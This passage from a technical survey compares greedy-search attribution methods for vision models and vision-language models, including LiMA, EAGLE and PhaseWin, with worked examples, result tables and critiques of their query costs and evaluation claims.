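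They also tested whether the most important point on each map lay on the object. It did for 98.9% of the MS COCO detections, compared with 95.0% for D-RISE. This test does not reuse the search's score, but it measures agreement with a human-drawn box rather than faithfulness.

For failed detections, the target was the correct box and class. Some prefix of the ranking led Grounding DINO to the right answer for 70% of misclassified MS COCO objects and 41% of missed ones, compared with 50% and 27% for D-RISE. As with the birds, this shows that the search can find a masked image that the model gets right, but not that the hidden regions caused the original mistake.

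Visual Precision Search turns its ranking into a heatmap by giving the first region a fixed value. Each later region gets the previous region's value minus the absolute change in score from adding the later region. A region that changes the score only slightly therefore gets a colour similar to that of the region ranked just before it. This rule misrepresents regions that work as a pair. If the first adds little until the second is present, adding the second causes a large jump in score, so the heatmap shows the second as far less important than the first, even though the higher score depends on both. The rule does not change the ranking, so the AUC scores are unaffected.

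### LiMA ranks regions from both ends

In April 2025 the group released *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper with the same main title as the 2024 one. It presents LiMA, which keeps the four terms of SMDL-Attribution but weights them unequally: 20 for consistency, 5 for collaboration, 0.05 for confidence and 0.01 for effectiveness. LiMA divides the image into 49 superpixels by default and needs no starting map. For models such as CLIP, which match images to text, the target vector is the text encoder's representation of the class name.

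The main change is a search that fills the ranking from the top and the bottom at the same time:

1. It scores every unranked region together with those already at the top, and adds the best one to the top group.
2. From the same scores, it takes the eight regions that helped least as candidates for the bottom.
3. It scores each candidate together with the regions already at the bottom, and places the one with the lowest score just above them.
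4. It repeats these steps until few enough regions remain to rank in the ordinary way.

Each round ranks two regions, so the number of unranked regions shrinks twice as fast. With 49 regions, this takes 805 evaluations instead of 1,225. Chen and colleagues give query counts of 1,660 for this method and 2,500 for plain greedy search. Each count is 50 more than two queries per evaluation, and the effectiveness term, which needs a run on each region by itself, would explain 49 of those 50. With many regions, the saving approaches one half, because the extra evaluations for the bottom candidates grow only linearly with the number of regions.

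On ImageBind, a model that places images, text and sound in a common feature space, the time per image fell from 32 to 20 seconds. This is the reported 1.6-fold speed-up. It came at a cost in quality:

| Search on ImageBind | Seconds | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy | 32 | 0.810 | 0.126 |
| Both ends, 1 candidate | 16 | 0.645 | 0.205 |
| Both ends, 8 candidates | 20 | 0.746 | 0.128 |
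| Both ends, 16 candidates | 25 | 0.754 | 0.127 |

Doubling the number of candidates from eight to sixteen recovers little of the lost insertion score, probably because the shortcut depends on diminishing returns. If a region's gain could only shrink as the top group grew, a region that helped little now would never help much later, and moving it to the bottom would be fairly safe. But if a region helps only alongside another that is not yet visible, the search may move it to the bottom before its value becomes apparent. Plain greedy search at least rescores it in every round.

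The abstract reports results on eight foundation models. The tests on ImageNet photographs in the latest version cover nine models, counting two variants of CLIP, with 5,000 correctly classified images for each:

| Model | LiMA insertion | RISE insertion | LiMA deletion | RISE deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| CLIP (ResNet-101) | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
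| ImageBind | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| LanguageBind | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| ViT-L | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Swin-L | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Vision Mamba | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

LiMA scores better than RISE on both tests for every model, across several quite different network designs. However, LiMA used 1,660 queries per image while RISE used only 500, compared with 4,000 or 8,000 masks in the original RISE experiments. Some of the difference may therefore come from noise in RISE's averages.

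LiMA's advantage is also less consistent on μFidelity, a test further from its objective. μFidelity is the correlation between the importance that a map assigns to hidden areas and the resulting drop in the model's score. Chen and colleagues report that on ResNet-101, LiMA scored 0.42 and HSIC-Attribution 0.58. HSIC-Attribution was also ahead on the ResNet version of CLIP and, very slightly, on LanguageBind. Chen and colleagues object that μFidelity suits models whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, which real networks need not be. The objection is fair, but insertion and deletion are biased in LiMA's favour, because they measure nearly what it maximises.

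How the image is divided also affects the results. With regions from Segment Anything, a model that outlines whole objects and their parts, LiMA's insertion AUC on CLIP was 0.72 and its deletion AUC was 0.19, about twice the deletion AUC with superpixels. Some of these regions are so large that they contain both helpful and harmful areas, and the search cannot select one without the other. Smaller superpixels help little on correctly classified images. Going from 49 to 100 regions on ImageBind raised insertion AUC from 0.746 to 0.749 and lowered deletion AUC from 0.128 to 0.120, but increased the time per image from 20 to 158 seconds.

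### How the claim of submodularity changed

The first version of the LiMA paper repeated the 2024 claims that the four-term score is submodular and monotone. It described a diminishing effect as more of the input becomes visible and derived a guarantee of 1 − 1/e − ε for the search from both ends. The ε allows for the chance that the restricted candidate lists miss good regions.

The same version contained evidence that fits poorly with these claims. Chen and colleagues counted how often adding a single region changed the model's response by more than 0.5, and found such jumps more often in larger models trained on more data. They also found drops of more than 0.5 more often in misclassified images than in correctly classified ones. A monotone score should never fall when a region is added, but the score's consistency term, which has by far the largest weight, is closely tied to the model's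 response.

The latest version, as of October 2026, withdraws the theoretical claim. It calls the objective "composite" instead of submodular, and says the method handles both redundant and complementary regions without assuming submodularity or monotonicity. It claims no approximation bound for the search from both ends, and presents the comparison with plain greedy search as an empirical trade-off between quality and time. It also weakens the claim about misclassified images, describing the regions that restore the correct answer as counterfactual evidence about the model, not as formally identified causes.

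The revision keeps the default weights and the candidate list of eight regions, so it affects the conclusions the results can support more than the method itself. Without the guarantee, the theory does not limit how far a greedy ranking can fall below the best one. The ImageBind comparison cannot provide that limit either, because it measures LiMA against plain greedy search, whose distance from the optimum is unknown.

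## Greedy search applied to generated tokens, 2025 to early 2026

A classifier's decision can be measured by the probability of one class, but a model that writes a sentence computes a probability for every token, and many of these hardly depend on the picture. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, showed a painting to LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, which answered "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci." They then blurred the image completely and remeasured the probability of each token in that answer. The words "painting", "was" and "by" stayed about as likely as before, because grammar and context largely determine them. The later pieces of the name also stayed about as likely, since "ardo da Vinci" is easy to predict after "Leon". When the model wrote a new answer from the blurred image, it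 named Vincent van Gogh.

Sometimes the whole answer barely depends on the image. MMVP is a set of 300 questions about images that CLIP has trouble telling apart. For 25% of these questions, blurring the image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30%. For Cambrian, a model with several image encoders, this happened for 3%. A heatmap for such an answer would highlight some regions anyway, so a method for explaining generated text needs to identify which tokens depend on the image.

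With the text held fixed, one query returns the probability of every token in the answer, so scoring a whole sentence takes no more queries than scoring a single word.

### Gradients, activations and sampled coalitions

Xing and colleagues' own method adapts iGOS++, which uses gradients to optimise a soft mask. For each token, they subtract the log-probability with the blurred image from the log-probability with the original. They select the tokens whose difference exceeds a threshold, excluding the first token of the answer, and optimise the mask for the total log-probability of the selected tokens. On MMVP with LLaVA-1.5, this selection gave an insertion AUC of 0.811 and a deletion AUC of 0.366, compared with 0.784 and 0.403 when they used the probability of the whole sentence. Results on two other question sets were mixed. They also replaced the separate insertion and deletion masks of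 iGOS++ with a single mask, which cut the time per answer from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds but made most scores slightly worse.

*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, TAM, that needs no masked images. It multiplies the model's features at each image position by the output layer's weights for the token being explained. The map for "fork" may also highlight the plate, because "plate" came earlier in the caption. TAM therefore subtracts a scaled average of the earlier tokens' maps, giving more weight to the tokens most related to the current one. A filter then removes isolated bright spots. In tests by the EAGLE team, TAM took 1.7 to 4.9 seconds per image. The subtraction treats overlap between two words' maps as interference, so if the plate did help the model predict "fork", TAM would hide real evidence. Li and colleagues evaluated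 the maps by their overlap with human-drawn object outlines. They argued that masking tests are invalid because the model writes different text when the image is masked, but masking tests avoid this problem if they hold the earlier words fixed.

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) combines attention weights with gradients to make one map for an entire response. It takes one forward pass, then one backward pass per generated token. Shen argues that masking methods are impractical for long responses because the number of forward passes grows with image resolution and text length. In a search over a fixed number of regions with fixed text, that number does not grow with either, though longer text makes each pass slower.

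Another family of methods samples *coalitions*, or combinations of visible regions, to estimate *Shapley values*. A region's Shapley value is the average gain from adding it, over every order in which the regions could be added. For the sufficiency scores in the original carriage table, the values are 0.42 for the cab, 0.24 for the wheels and 0.14 for the horse, which add up to the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. In the variant where the horse and wheels form the best pair, the cab still has the highest value. Like RISE, these methods average over combinations instead of searching for the best one.

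*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) applies this idea to whole objects, which a segmentation model outlines first. PixelSHAP hides some of the objects, has the model write a new reply, and measures how similar in meaning it is to the original. Because it compares only the text of the replies, it works on commercial models that do not reveal their probabilities. It took about 15 to 74 seconds per image and needs only slightly more queries than there are objects, because it mostly hides one object at a time. As a result, it may overlook two objects when either one alone is enough to produce the same reply. In the main test, GPT-4o wrote a question about a particular object in each photograph. PixelSHAP ranked that object first 67% of the time for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50% for LLaVA-1.5, while choosing the most central object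 succeeded 37% of the time. A miss could mean that the explanation was wrong or that the model relied on something else.

In *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues divide the image into 144 patches and query the model on 1,000 randomly masked versions. They train a small two-layer network to predict how probable the original answer is given which patches are visible, then estimate Shapley values by sampling from this network, which takes much less computation to run. One explanation takes about 150 seconds for a model with seven billion parameters and 200 seconds for one with 13 billion, using four RTX 4090 graphics cards. On yes-or-no questions about objects, removing the 10% of pixels ranked most important sharply lowered the probability of the answer, while removing the 90% ranked least important hardly changed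 it. However, the Shapley values describe the small network rather than the vision-language model, and 1,000 examples are few for learning how 144 patches interact, since there are 10,296 pairs alone.

### EAGLE's score for several tokens

Chen and colleagues released EAGLE (Explaining Autoregressive Generation by Language priors or Evidence) in September 2025, revised it in January 2026, and published it at CVPR 2026. EAGLE takes the greedy search from Visual Precision Search and replaces the detector's scores with token probabilities, so it needs access to those probabilities but not to gradients or internal features.

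Suppose we want to explain n tokens, v_1 to v_n. Let V be the set of all regions and S a subset of them. The scores are

sufficiency(S) = Σ_i p(v_i | S, prompt, words before v_i),

necessity(S) = Σ_i [1 − p(v_i | V∖S, prompt, words before v_i)],

F(S) = sufficiency(S) + necessity(S).

Here V∖S is the image with the regions in S hidden. For a single token, F is the two-sided score from the carriage table, and for n tokens it is at most 2n.

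If the image has no effect on a token, that token adds p to every set's sufficiency and 1 − p to its necessity. The total is always 1, so the token cannot affect the ranking. EAGLE can therefore explain a whole sentence without first selecting the visual words, whereas the adapted iGOS++ selects them first. Chen and colleagues also claim that the attribution is unaffected even when the target is a token that depends strongly on language. This is doubtful when such a token is the only target. For "of", for example, all sets score nearly the same, and tiny differences decide the ranking. EAGLE also rescales its heatmaps, so these differences can look as large as those for "carriage".

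Adding probabilities also lets a gain for one word offset a loss for another. A region that raises the probability of "horse" by 0.3 and lowers that of "carriage" by 0.2 has a net gain of 0.1. The best set for a sentence may therefore explain one of its words poorly.

EAGLE formally seeks the ordering of regions that maximises the sum of F over all its prefixes. If the regions are equal in size and the insertion and deletion tests use the same masking baseline as the search, this is almost the same as maximising insertion AUC minus deletion AUC, because the sufficiency scores form the insertion curve and the necessity scores form an inverted deletion curve. EAGLE's good results on these tests therefore mainly show that its search works.

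### One greedy step with two target words

EAGLE runs the same greedy loop as the earlier papers, by default on 64 superpixels. At each step it adds the region that gives the highest F. A full ranking takes 4,160 queries.

Consider the three-region photograph again, but with both "horse" and "carriage" as targets. The probabilities for "carriage" come from the earlier table, and those for "horse" are also invented. The first step tests each region separately:

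| Region | "horse", region alone | "carriage", region alone | "horse", region hidden | "carriage", region hidden | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cab | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.40 |
| wheels | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| horse | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 1.85 |

For the horse, F is 0.60 + 0.20 + (1 − 0.15) + (1 − 0.80) = 1.85. The search picks the horse first, whereas a search for "carriage" alone would pick the cab. The step takes six queries, the same as for one word, because each query returns the probabilities of both words.

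Suppose that in the next step the horse and cab together score 3.10 and the horse and wheels 2.60. The search then adds the cab second and the wheels last, which brings the final score to 3.55.

EAGLE turns this ranking into a heatmap with the same rule as Visual Precision Search. The first region scores 0, and each later region scores the previous region's score minus the absolute change in F when it is added. The horse gets 0, the cab −1.25 and the wheels −1.70, which become 1, 0.26 and 0 when rescaled to between 0 and 1. The cab looks much less important than the horse, although it raised F by 1.25, nearly as much as the horse's 1.40 (from 0.45 for the empty set).

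### Separating visual evidence from language

EAGLE also gives each token an *influence score*, meant to measure how strongly the token depends on the image. Comparing the original image with a blank or blurred one can miss this dependence. For example, a word's probability might start at 0.5, rise to 0.9 as the first regions appear, and fall back to 0.5 when the whole image is visible, so comparing only the start and end would show no effect.

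Chen and colleagues therefore use the probabilities along the whole ranking. If p_r is the token's probability with the first r regions visible, its influence score is

I = Σ_r (p_r − min_j p_j),

where both r and j run from 1 to the number of regions. A token whose probability never changes gets zero. A high score is supposed to indicate visual evidence, and a low one a language prior, meaning that the earlier words already made the token likely.

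Excluding the blank image from the minimum can distort the score. In the example, the probability of "horse" is 0.60, 0.75 and then 0.80 as regions are added, which gives an influence score of 0 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. The probability of "carriage" is 0.20, 0.70 and then 0.90, which gives a score of 1.20. The image raises both probabilities by similar amounts, from 0.05 to 0.80 for "horse" and from 0.10 to 0.90 for "carriage". "Horse" scores low because most of its increase comes from the first region, and the formula ignores that part. If the blank image counted as a possible minimum, "horse" would score 2.00 and "carriage" 1.50. With 64 small regions, the first one will usually matter less, but the problem remains for a word that depends on a single small detail.

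The paper's main formula for the score also adds up each p_r minus the minimum, while the algorithm in the supplement adds up the maximum minus each p_r. Both versions give zero to a token whose probability stays constant, but they can rank other tokens in opposite orders. Suppose that one word's probability is 0.1 with the first of 64 regions visible and 0.9 from the second region on, while another word stays at 0.1 until the last region raises it to 0.9. The main formula gives 50.4 to the first word and 0.8 to the second, and the supplement's version reverses these scores. The main formula better fits the idea of concentrated visual evidence, but both versions depend on how many regions the search needs before the probability changes, as well as on how much the image changes it.

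### Faithfulness on captions and questions

The main experiments compared EAGLE with the adapted iGOS++ and with LLaVA-CAM, which applies a gradient-based heatmap method to token probabilities. They covered captions for MS COCO photographs and answers to MMVP questions, using the open models LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5. The caption prompt asked for one factual sentence of at most 20 words and told the model to leave out anything not clearly visible, which favours words that depend on the image.

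These results count every token in the sentence:

| Task and model | EAGLE insertion | Best baseline insertion | EAGLE deletion | Best baseline deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.5970 | 0.5298 | 0.4554 | 0.5168 |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.6479 | 0.5328 | 0.4345 | 0.4891 |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.7006 | 0.5605 | 0.4597 | 0.5072 |
| Captions, InternVL3.5 4B | 0.7665 | 0.6271 | 0.4650 | 0.5726 |
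| MMVP, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.7960 | 0.7756 | 0.7474 | 0.7698 |
| MMVP, Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.8052 | 0.7742 | 0.7338 | 0.7613 |

With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, EAGLE's insertion score was 25% above the best baseline on captions but only 4.3% above it on MMVP. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to MMVP answers relying more on reasoning and language than captions do. In one of their examples, the question is whether a rabbit is facing left or right, and the model answers "The rabbit is facing to the right." With the earlier words fixed, only "right" depends much on the picture. The other tokens keep both curves high whatever the ranking, which limits how much one method can outscore another.

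To reduce this effect, Chen and colleagues also scored only the *sensitive tokens*, those whose probability changes by more than 0.2 when the entire image is masked. On captions with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, EAGLE's insertion score for these tokens was 0.6337, against 0.4467 for the best baseline, and its deletion score was 0.2988, against 0.3623. On MMVP with the same model, its insertion score was 18.6% better but its deletion score only 1.8% better. Because this test compares only the full image with the fully masked one, it can miss the tokens that motivated the influence score, whose probability rises and then falls.

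Much of EAGLE's lead is over baselines that rank regions poorly in this setting. A random ranking would, on average, get the same score for insertion and deletion if both tests masked regions in the same way, because reversing a ranking swaps its two scores. On captions with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, LLaVA-CAM scored 0.5605 for insertion and 0.5464 for deletion, so it did little better than chance. With the 3B version, its insertion score was lower than its deletion score. iGOS++ did somewhat better on captions, with 0.5603 and 0.5072 on the 7B model, but its two scores were almost identical on MMVP with LLaVA-1.5 (0.7717 and 0.7698).

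The MMVP result for iGOS++ is hard to reconcile with the large gap between insertion and deletion that Xing and colleagues reported for the same method, model and question set. The two evaluations evidently disagree about iGOS++ by more than the margins they report between methods. Xing and colleagues rescaled the scores relative to the original and baseline images and kept only the 35% of MMVP questions for which the image clearly mattered. Rescaling widens an existing gap but cannot create one. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference, but in the EAGLE paper the gap for iGOS++ is tiny even on sensitive tokens (0.5825 and 0.5781). The masking baseline could also matter, since the insertion score of iGOS++ on MMVP fell from 0.811 to 0.644 when Xing and colleagues replaced the blurred baseline with a blank one.

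Another experiment explained individual object words in MS COCO captions and added TAM as a baseline. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the results were:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Highest score | Seconds | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.4170 | 0.4771 | 0.8041 | 24.5 | 44.3 GB |
| iGOS++ | 0.4816 | 0.3478 | 0.8080 | 53.1 | 82.1 GB |
| TAM | 0.5768 | 0.3167 | 0.8240 | 4.9 | 18.8 GB |
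| EAGLE | 0.8109 | 0.2127 | 0.9194 | 435.6 | 18.0 GB |

TAM is the strongest competitor here, with a clear gap between its insertion and deletion scores. But on LLaVA-1.5 it scored 0.3860 for insertion and 0.4162 for deletion, again no better than chance. Chen and colleagues attribute this to TAM's dependence on the model's internal activations. Li and colleagues had reported gains for LLaVA-1.5 too, but they measured overlap with object outlines, so the two results are not directly comparable.

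The column of highest scores gives the largest probability that any prefix of the ranking reached, averaged over the images. Every insertion test ends with the full image, so even a poor ranking should reach at least the full image's probability. LLaVA-CAM's 0.8041 is therefore an upper limit on the average probability of the word given the full image. EAGLE's 0.9194 means that it usually found a masked image that made the word more likely than the full image did. Some of these masks may remove distracting objects, while others may produce an odd picture that happens to suit the word, and the insertion score can't be used to tell them apart. EAGLE also led on tests of pointing at the named object and diagnosing wrong yes-or-no answers, which rely less directly on the search's own score.

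### What each term and extra region contributes

Chen and colleagues also ran the search with each half of the score separately, on captions with Qwen2.5-VL 7B:

| Score that the search maximised | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 0.6981 | 0.5253 |
| Necessity only | 0.6176 | 0.4613 |
| Both | 0.7006 | 0.4597 |

Dropping necessity halves the number of queries and lowers the insertion score by only 0.0025, but it makes the deletion score considerably worse. The second query per set therefore adds little for someone who only wants a set of regions that makes the caption likely.

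These figures also allow a partial check on the main comparison, because each one-sided search is scored on a test it did not optimise. The necessity-only search reached an insertion score of 0.6176, well above the best baseline's 0.5605, although it never tested whether its regions were sufficient by themselves. This is better evidence for the greedy method than the headline result. But the sufficiency-only search had a deletion score of 0.5253, worse than iGOS++ at 0.5072, so EAGLE's lead on deletion depends on including deletion in the objective.

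As with Visual Precision Search, the combined search did slightly better on insertion than the sufficiency-only search, though the difference here is tiny.

A second ablation varied the number of regions:

| Regions | Queries | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1,332 | 0.6869 | 0.4587 |
| 50 | 2,550 | 0.6901 | 0.4514 |
| 64 | 4,160 | 0.7006 | 0.4597 |

Increasing the number of regions from 36 to 64 improves the insertion score by 0.0137, but it makes deletion very slightly worse and takes about three times as many queries. With 36 regions, EAGLE keeps about 90% of its insertion lead over the best baseline. Finer regions may still be worthwhile for small objects, but averages over whole captions show little evidence of it.

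### Time and memory

EAGLE took 283 seconds to explain an object word with LLaVA-1.5, 371 with Qwen2.5-VL 3B, 377 with InternVL3.5 4B and 436 with Qwen2.5-VL 7B. These times are about 7 to 29 times as long as those of LLaVA-CAM and iGOS++, though Chen and colleagues describe EAGLE as roughly ten times slower. They are 80 to 170 times as long as TAM's.

Explaining several words separately multiplies the running time. The first step tests the same single regions for every word, so the searches can share those 128 queries. After that, each word may lead to a different choice of region and need its own queries. At 436 seconds each, separate explanations for all the words in a 20-word caption would take about 2.4 hours, or slightly less with the shared first step. TAM computes its maps for all the words from the features of a single generation.

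EAGLE needs much less GPU memory than gradient methods. For whole captions with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, it used 17.7 GB, compared with 47.2 GB for LLaVA-CAM and 96.9 GB for iGOS++. Gradient methods must store intermediate results from the forward pass for the backward pass, while EAGLE only runs the model forwards. The model's seven billion parameters already take up 14 GB at two bytes each, so the search adds little. The difference can determine whether an explanation is possible on a single graphics card. EAGLE has no such advantage over TAM, which uses about as much memory.

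In the supplement, Chen and colleagues name two limitations. Repeated selection makes EAGLE harder to scale than lightweight visualisation methods, and it explains and partly corrects hallucinations (claims that do not match the image) but does not prevent them. They plan to develop more efficient attribution algorithms. They also suggest that EAGLE "clarifies a potential upper bound" for attribution in these models, but their experiments do not establish such a bound because they compare EAGLE only with other methods, not with the best possible ordering.

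## Reducing the number of model queries, 2026

A full greedy ranking of 64 regions takes 4,160 queries because the search rescores every remaining region at each step. Many of these scores barely change. If showing the sky had no effect on the score for the word "carriage" when only the cab was visible, it will probably have none once the wheels are visible too, but greedy search still rescores it. Reusing old scores could avoid most of the queries, provided the search can identify which scores are out of date.

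### Lazy and stochastic greedy search

Michel Minoux published the best-known shortcut, *lazy greedy*, in 1978. The search keeps a list of regions sorted by their last measured gains. At each step, it remeasures the gain of the top region. If the new gain is at least as large as the next region's old gain, the search accepts the top region without checking the rest. Otherwise, it moves that region down the list and rechecks the new top region.

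Lazy greedy search selects the same regions as plain greedy search, apart from ties, when the score is submodular. A region's gain then never grows as more regions become visible, so its old gain is an upper limit on its current one. If a region's updated gain is higher than every other region's old gain, it must be the best choice, and the other gains don't need to be recomputed.

Without submodularity, a region's old gain is not an upper bound on its current gain. In the original carriage table, the wheels alone raise the two-sided score by 0.40 and the horse alone raises it by 0.20. Once the cab is visible, lazy greedy recomputes the gain for the wheels, gets 0.65 and accepts them without recomputing the gain for the horse. The choice happens to be correct, because the horse's gain has risen only to 0.45. If it had risen to 0.70, lazy greedy would have picked the wrong region without detecting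 the error.

The saving is also modest. In *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report it as about 30% of the evaluations, or a 1.3-fold speed-up.

*Lazier Than Lazy Greedy* (Mirzasoleiman et al., 2015) describes *stochastic greedy*, which scores a random sample of the remaining regions at each step and adds the best one. To choose k regions out of n, it samples about (n/k) · ln(1/ε) regions per step, where a smaller ε gives a larger sample and a stronger guarantee. With ε = 0.1, choosing 6 regions out of 64 requires scoring 25 sets per step and 150 in total, compared with 369 for plain greedy search. The method does not rely on gains computed in earlier steps, but its guarantee still requires a monotone submodular score.

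Sampling regions at each step suits a top-k mask better than a full ranking. A full ranking requires k = n, for which the sample-size formula gives only two or three regions per step, so the first choice would be close to random. This matters because the insertion and deletion curves depend heavily on the first few choices.

### One phase of PhaseWin

PhaseWin reuses stored gains and occasionally does a full rescan. Gu and colleagues presented it for object detectors at CVPR 2026 and extended it to classifiers and captions in June 2026. PhaseWin keeps the two-sided score of the earlier greedy methods and changes only which sets of regions the search evaluates.

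The search runs in phases:

1. A *global scan* measures the gain from adding each remaining region to those already selected, and stores the results.
2. The region with the largest gain joins the ranking as the *anchor*. Its gain becomes the reference for the rest of the phase.
3. Two thresholds, each a fixed fraction of the anchor's gain, sort the other regions. The search keeps those at or above the higher threshold, discards those at or below the lower one, and defers the rest to the next phase.
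4. The kept regions with the largest stored gains enter a *window*, usually of 16 regions. The search rechecks regions from the window with the current selection visible, and adds more from the queue as places open up.
5. If a rechecked gain falls below a set fraction of the reference, the phase ends and a new scan begins. Otherwise, the search either accepts the region, whose gain becomes the new reference, or postpones it to explore alternatives.

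Suppose the carriage photograph has eight regions, with the invented gains below. The higher threshold is 60% of the anchor's gain and the lower threshold is 2.5% of it, the values Gu and colleagues use for 50 regions. The phase ends when a gain falls below half the reference. The example omits the optional postponement.

| Region | Gain in the scan | Sorted as | Gain when rechecked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
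| cab | 0.50 | anchor | – | accepted |
| rear wheel | 0.36 | kept | 0.32 | accepted |
| horse | 0.34 | kept | 0.24 | accepted |
| front wheel | 0.32 | kept | 0.08 | ends the phase |
| driver | 0.15 | deferred | – | next phase |
| harness | 0.10 | deferred | – | next phase |
| road | 0.04 | deferred | – | next phase |
| sky | 0.01 | discarded | – | – |

The thresholds are 0.30 and 0.0125. The rear wheel's new gain of 0.32 is more than half of 0.50, so the search accepts it and lowers the reference to 0.32. The horse's gain of 0.24 passes the same test and becomes the new reference. The front wheel now adds only 0.08, presumably because the rear wheel provides much the same evidence. This is less than half of 0.24, so the phase ends.

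The phase selected three regions by scoring 11 sets, which took 22 queries. Plain greedy search would have scored 8 + 7 + 6 = 21 sets, which would have taken 42 queries.

The next phase scans the front wheel, driver, harness and road. The printed pseudocode omits the step that would return the front wheel to the candidates, but Gu and colleagues describe deferring such regions. If the harness now adds 0.20 because the horse is visible, it may become the next anchor, even though it added only 0.10 at first. PhaseWin rescans to guard against the error that lazy greedy makes.

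The protection is incomplete, because the search detects a change only when it rechecks a region or scans again. If the driver's gain had risen from 0.15 to 0.40 as soon as the cab was visible, greedy search would have placed the driver second, but PhaseWin would have placed it fourth at best. PhaseWin also never reconsiders a discarded region. Gu and colleagues say they set the lower threshold so low that it rarely discards anything. As written, however, the rule also discards any region that lowers the score at the moment of the scan, even one that would raise the score once its neighbour was visible.

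The supplement to *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* describes a version of the search that differs in several details. It scans all remaining regions a second time after choosing the anchor, adds a few low-scoring ones at random, and, when gains drop, ends the phase only with some probability. Two runs on the same image can therefore produce different rankings. Gu and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds and report a variance below 2%.

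The experiments also replace the rule for ending a phase with one based on ratios of successive scores:

S_{k−2}/S_{k−1} − S_{k−1}/S_k ≤ τ.

If S_k is the score after k selections, this inequality holds whenever the gains are shrinking. Applied literally, it would end most phases almost immediately, so the formula alone is not enough to determine when a phase ends. Anyone reimplementing PhaseWin would need to check the released code.

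Reducing queries does not always reduce running time by the same proportion. Greedy search can run all the queries within a step in parallel, and in the example it needs three steps to select three regions. PhaseWin needs four, one for the scan and one for each recheck, because each recheck depends on the previous decision. Greedy search would therefore be faster in this example on hardware that could run a whole scan at once. Some of PhaseWin's window policies recheck several regions together, which reduces this problem. The number of queries matters more when the hardware can handle only a few masked images at a time, as is likely with a large vision-language model.

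### Captions

The caption experiment used 275 photographs from MS COCO and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. For each photograph, the target was the average probability of preselected words in the model's caption. Each photograph was to have 64 regions.

| Model | Search | Queries | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Greedy | 4,168.62 | 0.6405 | 0.4372 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | PhaseWin | 1,412.71 | 0.6351 | 0.4522 |
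| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Greedy | 2,931.52 | 0.6284 | 0.4350 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | PhaseWin | 1,401.60 | 0.6155 | 0.4467 |

PhaseWin used about a third of the queries on the smaller model and just under half on the larger one. Gu and colleagues describe this as a saving of about 2.8 times, but the ratios are 3.0 and 2.1. At EAGLE's speed on the 7B model, 1,400 queries would take about two and a half minutes, while a full greedy search over 64 regions would take more than seven.

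PhaseWin's insertion score was less than 1% below greedy search's on the 3B model and 2% below it on the 7B model. These percentages understate the loss, because even a random ranking would have scored about 0.53. The gap between the insertion and deletion scores is a better measure here because it is near zero for a random ranking. PhaseWin kept 90% of greedy search's gap on the 3B model and 87% on the 7B model. RISE, with 5,000 queries, had less than a third of PhaseWin's gap on both models.

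The losses were a little larger on the words that depend most on the image. For these, insertion fell from 0.5946 to 0.5736 on the smaller model and from 0.5721 to 0.5535 on the larger one.

Dividing the image into fewer regions also saves queries, and is simpler. With 36 regions instead of 64, EAGLE's plain greedy search used 1,332 queries on the 7B model and kept 98% of its insertion score, with no loss on deletion. PhaseWin's result on the same model is proportionally no better, and its deletion score got slightly worse. The two experiments used different images and target words, so the comparison is rough. Still, a faster search over many regions should at least beat plain greedy search over fewer regions when both use the same number of queries.

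### Classification and the difficult images

On ImageNet, Gu and colleagues tested three classifiers, each on 5,000 correctly classified and 2,000 misclassified images. They explained every misclassified image twice, once for the predicted label and once for the correct label. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and target, PhaseWin reduced the number of queries from 1,745 to 955 and kept 92.5% of greedy search's insertion score.

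PhaseWin lost the most when the target was a label the model had not chosen. It kept 95% of the insertion score on correctly classified images. On misclassified images, it kept 93% when explaining the model's wrong label and 87% when explaining the correct one. The correct-label score fell furthest with the ResNet version of CLIP, from 0.2747 to 0.2193. A weak target response probably makes early gains less reliable, and PhaseWin relies on them more than greedy search does.

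Gu and colleagues argue that a small group of images accounts for most of greedy search's advantage over PhaseWin. Greedy search's insertion AUC was more than 0.10 higher in 13.1% of the 27,000 comparisons, and these cases contributed 53.7% of its total advantage on the images where it did better. Without them, the gap was below 0.02. The share of such cases ranged from 7.7% for ResNet-101 to 20.1% for the ResNet version of CLIP, and the caption experiment had none.

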